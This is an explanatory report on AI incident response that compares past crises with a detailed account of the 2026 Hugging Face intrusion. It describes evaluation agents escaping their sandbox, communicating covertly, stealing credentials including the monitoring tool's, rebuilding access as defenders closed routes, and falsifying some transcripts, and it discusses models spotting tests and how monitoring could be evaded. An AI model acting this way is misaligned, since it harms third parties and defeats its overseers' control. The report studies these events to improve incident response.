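# Coordinating the response to an AI incident: lessons from flash crashes, NotPetya, the early pandemic and power failures

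## What makes a crisis fast, and what past crises can teach about AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes or nearly causes serious harm, and someone has to intervene. The system may have malfunctioned, been misused, or done something nobody asked for. Planning for such incidents is a new field that borrows heavily from the lessons of older emergencies, such as stock-market crashes, computer worms, epidemics and blackouts. In all of these, harm can spread before the people responsible for responding agree on what is happening.

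The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident more narrowly. Its 2024 definition, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an "AI hazard", according to a summary by the British trade body techUK. This distinction suits people who count events afterwards. The broader sense, which includes near misses, is more useful for studying responses, because someone deciding whether to shut a system down does not yet know whether the event will turn out to be an incident or a hazard.

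Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot promptly stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The looser definition also covers smaller events, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped their intended controls (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. It can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's error usually does damage only if a person acts on it.

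### Who can do what to a running model

Several firms may be involved in running one model. The developer makes it, the deployer uses it in a product or an office, and the cloud provider owns the computers it runs on. Some firms, such as Google, do all three.

A developer that keeps its model on servers it controls has the widest choice of measures. It can refuse certain requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model with a limited version. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling dangerous models after release, notes that only developers can restrict certain features, while cloud providers may share the ability to remove a model from use entirely. A cloud provider's measures are blunter. It can stop machines or close an account, which may also stop unrelated work.

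A company that deploys an AI agent can revoke its credentials and take it offline inside the company, as Goryachev points out on a personal blog, but it cannot change the underlying model. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

None of this amounts to a single off switch, because a powerful model runs across many machines. Also, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, anyone can download them and run the model. Hosting sites can remove their copies, Bengio and colleagues write, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

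### From the first sign to the effect

The response to an incident is a chain of five steps: detect, recognise, decide, act and verify. Suppose an AI agent at a bank begins to send payments to the wrong accounts. A monitoring program flags odd transfers (detect), and an employee identifies the agent as the cause (recognise). Someone with the authority to stop payments gives the order (decide), and an engineer revokes the agent's credentials (act). Somebody then checks that the transfers have stopped and that no other copy of the agent is still running (verify). Money keeps leaving until the fourth step takes effect, so an hour's delay at any earlier step allows another hour of wrong payments. A better detector therefore helps the bank little if no manager responds to its alarm until Monday.

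Published schemes divide incident management into different phases. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits response into containing the system and neutralising the threat. Verification means confirming that the alarm is real before anyone acts. Gruetzemacher also wants a check before anyone lifts the restrictions. China's Emergency Response Law has four broader phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and warn people, then respond and rescue those affected, and finally rebuild. A Chinese standards committee has adopted these phases for AI emergencies, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

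A crisis is fast when the harm grows faster than the responsible people can get through the steps in this chain. A few minutes can be too little time for a stock exchange to respond, and a few weeks can be too little for a health ministry that must wait for test results, hospital reports and a cabinet meeting.

Much of the speed comes from connections, because in a cascade each part that fails overloads or infects the next. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced such failures to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of operation, sometimes along paths that nobody designed, which makes the path of a failure hard to see. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted by the essay site Hidden Cove), which leaves people no time to find that path.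 Perrow wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) recounts that a relief valve stuck open there and the operators could not form an accurate picture of the reactor in real time.

Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in 2018. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises the argument that AI systems are opaque and interact quickly, and that their designers have other goals besides safety and are racing one another. The theory offers no easy cure, because decentralising a system loosens its coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it reduces complexity but tightens the coupling, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). If every agent ran through one provider, responders would have one place to stop them all, but one fault there could also stop every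 customer. Perrow also argued that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, which applies to automatic shutdown systems as well as to physical safeguards such as valves.

Accidents are not inevitable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow himself attributed Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl to serious managerial failures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* finds a similar problem even at Three Mile Island, where staff had for years handled small anomalies with improvised workarounds.

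### Four crises

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated trading programs reacted to one another. In June 2017, the malicious software NotPetya spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world and left the computers it reached unusable. In the first weeks of COVID-19, from the end of December 2019, officials had to assess a new disease from only a few doubtful reports. Large power failures often begin with the loss of a line or a power station. The electricity shifts to other equipment, which may then disconnect as well, until a whole region loses power.

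### The case for learning from them

Serious AI incidents are still few, and nobody can stage a real catastrophe to see who would respond, but other fields have had crises we can learn from. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, and COVID-19. It concludes that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

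Chatham House names four factors behind the outcomes. Framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures. Authority lets someone bypass the usual vetoes, but the response fragments or stalls if others contest that authority. Institutional pathways are the legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures that turn a decision into action. Crises speed up the use of these pathways but rarely create them. The fourth factor is incentives, because reforms last only if the main actors' incentives align.

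These factors concern when a crisis leads to lasting rules. Such reform takes months or years, while an AI incident may allow only hours. Still, most of the factors have a counterpart in the response itself. For example, some British hospital trusts lacked a pathway for timely central advice during WannaCry and shut down their own systems as a precaution. The same case complicates the point about authority, because by that evening an independent security researcher with no official mandate had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. The evidence is also thin, since three cases cannot show the separate effect of four factors, and the paper itself describes the success of the 2008 response as disputed.

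*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on standing regimes rather than single crises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to argue over terms during one. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain warning signals within a fixed time. In the United States, a lead agency for each infrastructure sector brings owners and operators together through permanent channels. Mengesha finds the same elements in all three: advance commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a permanent place to meet.

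The pandemic regime is problematic evidence, however, because Chatham House presents COVID-19 as its cautionary tale. It finds that no adequate international mechanism functioned during the pandemic and that the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Mengesha concedes that capacity under the Regulations lags behind the formal commitments. At the national level, *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (Shostack and Dykstra, 2024) cites a group of experts who found that the American pandemic playbook did not explain what to do. A fast joint response therefore probably requires arrangements made in advance, but their existence on paper is poor evidence that they will work.

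### The case against

Investigators write far more reports about disasters than about faults that operators caught in time, so a practice that turns up in every disaster may be just as common where nothing went wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried to correct for this by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on an American patient-safety website, calls Perrow's theory more pessimistic than the Berkeley approach.

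It is hard to tell why a feared crisis did not happen, even when someone studies it. In *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, Collins judges as slightly overblown in hindsight Perrow's 1999 analysis of the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers misread the year 2000. But programmers had spent years repairing software, so a calm New Year's Day does not by itself show whether the repairs prevented a crisis or the danger was never large.

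Hindsight also distorts our view of the failures. Chatham House calls WannaCry avoidable, with a relatively simple fix, because the attackers used a known software flaw. But in May 2017 that flaw was one of thousands of known flaws that hospital technicians had to deal with. A fair lesson has to start from what people knew at the time and how many similar alarms had come to nothing.

The strongest doubts about comparing past crises with AI incidents concern AI itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system able to copy itself to new machines on its own could be difficult to contain. An AI system may also work against the responders. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends when someone breaks the connections that drive it, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts to each countermeasure.

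Mengesha adds that AI harms have unclear boundaries, since a cyberattack might disable the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. Nuclear and health authorities also learned by doing, over decades. If AI incidents are more severe and leave less time to respond, learning that way becomes too dangerous, and there is no long record of past incidents to learn from instead. The intrusion of July 2026 begins such a record, but a single case is of little use in predicting the next one.

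### What carries over from each crisis

These objections rule out drawing lessons from a past crisis just because it resembles an AI incident. A lesson applies to AI when the mechanism behind it is also present in AI incidents, and each of the four crises shares some mechanisms with them and lacks others.

The lessons of the flash crash apply best to accidents among AI agents. Trading programs reacting to one another caused a plunge in prices that nobody intended, and Gruetzemacher describes the same danger among AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee. In both cases, separating the programs stops the problem. Exchanges can do this in share trading because trades pass through them, under a common regulator and at prices everyone can see. They can also cancel some bad trades afterwards. AI agents work inside many companies' systems, with no common exchange to separate them,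 and some harm, such as a leaked file, can't be reversed.

NotPetya spread by itself, across borders and through connections that companies trusted, and a runaway agent could do the same. But NotPetya followed fixed instructions, so it could not read the responders' messages or invent a new method when they blocked the old one. The worm was harder to deal with in one respect, because it could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a large model needs specialised chips, usually in a data centre where the cloud provider can cut them off. Gruetzemacher doubts that this limit is secure, and imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, though it would run much more slowly.

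Recovery differs too. Shostack and Dykstra recall that an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco wiped 30,000 computers, but technicians could reinstall them. Reinstalling a computer does not stop a copy of an AI model running elsewhere.

Early COVID-19 shows the problem with building a plan on a false assumption. Shostack and Dykstra note that planners expected contagious people to show symptoms, which would have made airport screening effective. Testing AI models before release rests on a similar assumption, that a dangerous model will look dangerous when tested, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The pandemic's timescale does not carry over to AI. Shostack and Dykstra estimate that there were three months of warning before the pandemic, and they doubt that a digital crisis would allow as much. Responders to an AI incident have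 one advantage over doctors, because the developer of a model with unpublished weights can change it for all its users at once.

Power failures are the closest precedent for depending on a few AI suppliers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a scenario in which the major AI providers fail at once, bringing down banking, health care and food distribution. On a smaller scale, one provider could stop, sending its customers to a second, which then overloads. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warns that late or badly coordinated intervention can let such cascades continue. Grid operators can tell within seconds whether supply matches demand by watching a single number, the frequency of the alternating current. Engineers have agreed in advance on the values at which equipment disconnects, but AI systems have no agreed equivalent of either the measure or the thresholds.

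## Measuring a response against the clock: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

A response is in time only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible or too large to contain. The time available until then is the time budget, and responders spend it on the first four steps of the response chain. The test is therefore a sum:

time to detect + time to recognise + time to decide + time to act < time budget

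The clock starts with the harmful event, which may be long before anyone notices it. The sum excludes verification because, if the action worked, the harm has already stopped by the time someone checks. If the action failed, the responders must decide and act again, and the sum includes those steps too.

How much time responders have depends on how much harm people can bear and how the harm grows. It may grow steadily, double at regular intervals, or stay small until a cascade becomes unstoppable.

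### How harm grows

In the earlier example of an AI agent that sends a bank's payments to the wrong accounts, suppose the agent misdirects €2,000 a minute and the bank can absorb a loss of €600,000. The time budget is then 300 minutes. If the staff need 30 minutes to detect the problem, 60 to recognise the cause, 120 to decide and 15 to act, they finish after 225 minutes and the bank loses €450,000. Each further hour adds €120,000, so the bank could absorb the loss from a one-hour delay but not from a two-hour delay.

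Harm that spreads from machine to machine often doubles at regular intervals at first. If it starts at H and doubles every T minutes, after t minutes it reaches H × 2^(t/T). A delay of d minutes adds d/T doublings, so it multiplies the harm by 2^(d/T). Suppose a malicious program starts on 10 computers and doubles every 30 minutes. A response that takes three hours allows six doublings, by which time 640 computers are infected. One more hour allows two more doublings and quadruples the number to 2,560.

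The time budget here is T × log₂(L/H), where L is the largest harm the responders can handle. A team that can clean 1,000 computers has about 3 hours 20 minutes. Doubling the team adds only 30 minutes, the time it takes the number of infected computers to double. The formula suits the early stage of an outbreak, since growth slows when few uninfected computers are left.

In a cascade, a delay may do almost no harm up to a certain point, beyond which the whole system fails. Suppose four power lines carry 70 megawatts each and can safely carry 90. One line fails, and the other three now carry about 93 each. If they can stand this overload for ten minutes, the operator has that long to bring them back within their limit by disconnecting customers who use 10 megawatts in total. If the operator does nothing, a second line disconnects, and the last two then carry 140 megawatts each and fail within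 seconds. Responding in nine minutes instead of eleven therefore limits the blackout to a few customers instead of everyone.

Responders seldom know at first which kind of growth they face or when the incident began. Both problems arose in the intrusion at Hugging Face, the first AI incident with a detailed public record of the response.

### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the models as agents in a closed environment and turned off several of its products' safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents escaped and entered OpenAI's own research systems and then Hugging Face's, looking for ways to pass the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6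 Sol, took part.

Most of what is known about the response comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR's remit covered what the agents did but not how OpenAI responded, so the account of the response is largely OpenAI's own.

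The first signs came in May, during training. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they began leaving one another messages on an internal software service, and some also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both activities late that month, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service at 20:15 UTC the previous evening, so the alert came within about a day. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The responders misjudged how serious the activity was, perhaps because a test of hacking ability produces traffic that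 looks like an attack even when it runs as intended.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Staff investigated the next day, a Sunday, and found that someone had taken administrator-level control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after OpenAI says staff opened the incident. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, less than 47 hours after the repair.

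The repair was quick but addressed only part of the problem. The responders closed the weakness they knew of, and the rebuilding happened to erase the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or what it meant that agents were communicating. A team had seen the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had seen it too. Without this information, the leaders treated the outage as a security fault in one service and restarted the agents whose behaviour had caused it.

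### Hugging Face detects an unknown intruder

The first confirmed compromise came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when agents obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Within 26 minutes, they had shared the company's credentials on the message board, so stopping a single agent would no longer have been enough. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on the servers, and in under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers). METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack.

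Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute for four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130, which don't follow a simple growth pattern. Someone extrapolating from the jump between 10 and 11 July would have calculated a doubling time of just under nine hours and expected about 52,000 actions on 12 July, more than thirteen times the real number. The count fell partly because many of the agents' runs ended early that day, and METR does not know why. The doubling formula shows the effect of a delay while growth lasts, but it can't be used to predict when growth will end.

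The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test and a related one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest, about two days after the first confirmed compromise. An AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several weak signals and flagged the intrusion. According to the security vendor Anzenna, the system connected the signals correctly, but the alert never paged anyone. Hugging Face has since promised that a serious alert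 will page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem on the incident, writes for the training organisation SANS that the early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation.

Even after the defenders knew of the intruder, the agents rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed a route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. So the defenders had to find everything the agents had touched, and an unexpected obstacle slowed that search.

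### The blocked forensic work

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the record of the attack, which was too long for people to read quickly. It first tried leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The analysis required sending these models many real attack commands. The developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

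The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, which contained working credentials, inside the company.

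The filters thus lengthened the recognition step for the defenders but did not slow the agents, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face does not say how many hours it lost. The loss was probably modest, because the company specialises in open models and owns the computers to run them. A hospital or small business in the same position might have had to read the logs by hand or wait for an exemption.

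Removing the filters would create a different danger, since an attacker could also claim to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It recommends that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS gives the same advice, and Lee argues that a procedure for requesting exceptions cannot replace a model the team has already tested. A developer can also vet defenders in advance and give them less restricted versions of its models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme, but only after the two companies discovered their connection.

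Even with a working model, the team could not distinguish the test code the agents had scattered through the systems from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to SANS, Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still did not know who had attacked it and could not say which model was behind the agents. Schneier suggests that the same event would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If a government had been the victim, several days without a known culprit would have left plenty of time to accuse the wrong party.

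### OpenAI finds its own agents

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The developer of the agents thus approached their victim in the belief that it might be a victim too. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, on the basis of a talk by OpenAI, but the later technical report gives 17 July.)

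At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters), a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company's own research systems. This alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, finally led OpenAI to its agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert.

The agents gained further access during those hours. At 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48, one agent created a new administrator account, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the next morning.

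On 20 July, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Neither company had made the connection alone. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July. If it did, a conversation about evidence that day could have revealed the link three days sooner, and two days before the worst of the damage inside OpenAI.

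OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion. In this first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, and with beginning containment before the two companies were in contact. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI had not said which data the agents reached or how long they had access, and that the two companies described the path of the attack differently.

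Stopping everything took far longer than stopping the first runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the software service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By the end of the day, they had blocked ExploitGym from starting. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and delayed other large training runs. But staff then found another version from the same family in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

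### Where the time went

The dates and times show how long each part of the response took. The intervals are approximate where OpenAI gives only a date.

| From | To | Interval | Step that took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | First confirmed compromise of Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | About 2 weeks | Recognising the danger and deciding to stop |
| First confirmed compromise | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours 25 minutes | Detecting |
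| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | OpenAI recognises the link, 20 July | About 4 days | Recognising |
| OpenAI's alert | First runs stopped, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognising, deciding and acting |
| First runs stopped | Last known version shut down, 29 July | About 10 days | Acting and verifying |

Measured from the first confirmed compromise, OpenAI took almost 205 hours to begin stopping its agents, and detection took up 97 per cent of that time. Even a perfect response to the alert of 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, because the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, nearly six days before the alert. By this measure OpenAI failed the time-budget test. Hugging Face's own defenders limited the damage, helped by the unexplained end of many agents' runs.

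The result changes if the clock starts on 27 June, about two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had an alert that day and had identified the correct evaluation, so detection had worked. On this measure, the most damaging failure was the judgement that the run could continue, which the company repeated when it restarted its evaluations on 7 July. The earlier start is more useful for planning a response because it includes the period when OpenAI could still have prevented the intrusion.

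An order to stop on 27 June might not have been enough by itself. OpenAI did interrupt the agents on 5 July, but they were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A pause followed by an equally narrow repair would probably only have postponed the intrusion. The responders needed to stop the agents and to understand that the problem was the agents' behaviour and not just a faulty service.

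The importance of the June alert is also easier to see now than it was then. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has not published how many similar alerts on-call staff investigated and rightly dismissed, and without that number nobody can say how unreasonable the advice was. But the May observation weakens this defence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes both warnings, which together showed that the agents had kept up the forbidden behaviour for a month. Anyone who knew of both would have had a much stronger case for stopping.

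Weekends may also have slowed the response. The alert of 27 June, the investigation of the outage, the first compromise of Hugging Face and the alert of 19 July all fell on a weekend. Neither company blames staffing for the delays, and the timing could be chance. But agents work at the same pace on weekends, so a response plan that relies on office hours loses two days of response time every week.

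### What OpenAI has promised to change

OpenAI's revised plan addresses both the late detection and the hesitation afterwards. The company is extending what it calls chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round safeguards. It aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. When a monitor finds something worrying, the company wants to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

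A second 30-minute limit applies to the decision whether to pause an activity. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and cannot establish in that time that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause it. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt evaluations company-wide by type of task, agent or workload.

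The rest of the plan covers escalation (who must be told of a problem) and decision rights (who may order what). OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, ranked by severity. It includes attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. Under these rules, staff would have had to escalate the messages of May and June. The plan will also specify which teams must join a response and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify other affected parties and approve a restart. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI published the plan in August, and the plan did not say which people or posts would hold these powers.

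The 19 July alert provides a rough test of the new limits. If staff had received notice within 30 minutes and paused the runs 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, before they read the stored secrets at 14:43. But this would have cut only about four and a half hours from the 205 that had passed since the first compromise. Most of the improvement has to come from earlier detection and from acting on early signs.

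OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a one-hour response would have finished well before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitors retrospectively, on an incident whose course it already knew, and used that knowledge to improve them for the test. Future agents may behave differently or leave less reliable evidence, and METR already found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

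Even an hour can be too long. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed intrusions by their models into real systems during testing. The next intrusion may move faster. If the harm doubled every five minutes, it would grow 4,096-fold (2^12) in an hour.

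## Noticing trouble and getting the warning to someone who can act

Most of the time OpenAI lost in July 2026 was spent detecting the trouble, although its staff had seen early signs of it in May and June. Detection latency is the time between the start of a harmful event and when someone who can act learns of it, so it includes any time a warning spends with people who can't act.

Three failures lengthen this time. There may be no signal, because nobody measures what is going wrong or the instrument has broken. There may be a signal that nobody sees, or someone may see it but not understand it, as happened at OpenAI with the alert of 27 June. Extra sensors help only when the signal is missing. All three failures occurred within two hours in northern Ohio on 14 August 2003, just before the largest blackout in North American history.

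### A control room without alarms

FirstEnergy ran the power grid in northern Ohio, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid. Each company had a regional coordinator that monitored a wider area and was supposed to help in emergencies. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), and AEP's was PJM. The rules required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or power station. After a loss, they had 30 minutes to get the grid back to a state where it could survive another.

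At 15:05, 61 minutes before the cascade began, FirstEnergy's grid still met this standard, according to the official investigation's final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. The grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

The control room's computers were supposed to sound an alarm when equipment failed or crossed a safe limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, which the operators could have checked screen by screen. But the system could not notify them that its alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean the grid was operating normally.

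Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines failed after touching trees that had grown too tall. The first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and no alarm sounded for any of the three failures. The frequency of the current gave no warning either, staying within normal bounds until 16:09 because the problem was in the voltage and in the load on particular lines.

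MISO should have noticed what FirstEnergy missed. It had a computer model that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and a second program that used the result to calculate which further failures would cause an overload. At 12:15 the model began to give bad results because its data showed a line as working when it was out of service. An analyst switched off the model's automatic schedule and corrected the error, but forgot to switch the schedule back on before going to lunch.

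Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the schedule, but the model failed again. Another line in PJM's area had gone out of service at 14:02, and MISO's model did not receive the line's status automatically. When an engineer asked about that line at 15:09, a MISO operator said by mistake that it was working, and 20 minutes passed before anyone phoned PJM to check. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

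### Warnings that reached the wrong people

MISO received a signal when the first of FirstEnergy's lines failed. The signal appeared on its screens as a change in the position of some circuit breakers. An operator had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and nobody did. MISO found out about the failure that evening, while reviewing the log after the blackout.

FirstEnergy had a similar problem inside its own building. The computer running the alarm program failed at 14:41. The program, still stalled, moved to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who began repairs but did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main computer, and its diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. At 15:42 an operator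 told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick." This was the first they had heard of the alarm problem.

### Calls from the neighbours

The operators also received warnings by telephone. At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line, which FirstEnergy and AEP shared, cut out briefly and reconnected itself. AEP called five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing on their screens. They discussed the call among themselves but did not pursue it. At 15:19 AEP called again to say that equipment at its end of the line had confirmed the interruption. The FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. A minute later, AEP decided to treat some of its own readings as a fluke.

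More calls came from 15:35 onwards. Staff at two power stations reported voltage spikes, another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened near the Perry nuclear plant, and MISO warned of a possible overload. The operators now suspected a fault, but one guessed it was "somebody else's problem".

Each caller saw only a small part of the trouble, and the operators had a room full of screens that appeared to contradict the callers. The operators mistakenly treated the absence of alarms as evidence against the callers without checking that the screens were working. Reading the breaker positions directly would have shown whether the callers were right, but an operator did this only after AEP reported that a line had gone out of service for good. The operators would probably have taken the first call more seriously if they had known their alarms were broken.

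### The chance to prevent the cascade

FirstEnergy could still have saved most of the grid by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep it on for the rest. The investigators modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, or about 7 and 15 per cent of the area's demand. These cuts might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree. But the model indicated that they would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, and the loss of that line set off the cascade.

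The companies began to grasp the danger at about 15:46. By then, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand could have helped, and even that may have been too late. AEP and PJM had been preparing to reschedule electricity trades, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work, but the overloaded line failed less than ten minutes after they recognised the problem. The task force calculated that rescheduling would have done little anyway. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut customers off but did not know they needed to.

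Sammis–Star failed at 16:06. Over the next seven minutes or so, lines and power stations disconnected automatically, one after another, to avoid damage. The task force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), estimates that the outage affected 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

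### What became binding

Many of the necessary rules already existed. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, found seven violations of its standards. For example, FirstEnergy had not restored its safety margin within 30 minutes or warned its neighbours, and MISO had relied on out-of-date data. But those standards were voluntary, and NERC could not penalise anyone for ignoring them.

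The task force therefore recommended mandatory standards with penalties, and funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw. It also called for better training and certification of operators, as ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported. The US Congress made the standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory ones took effect in June 2007. A later standard requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm system fails. Enforcement alone might not have been enough in 2003. The task force said only that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

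### Why most alarms are false

FirstEnergy had too few alarms, but a company that responds by adding many sensitive ones will get too many warnings. Serious events are rare, so even a very good detector will mostly flag harmless ones.

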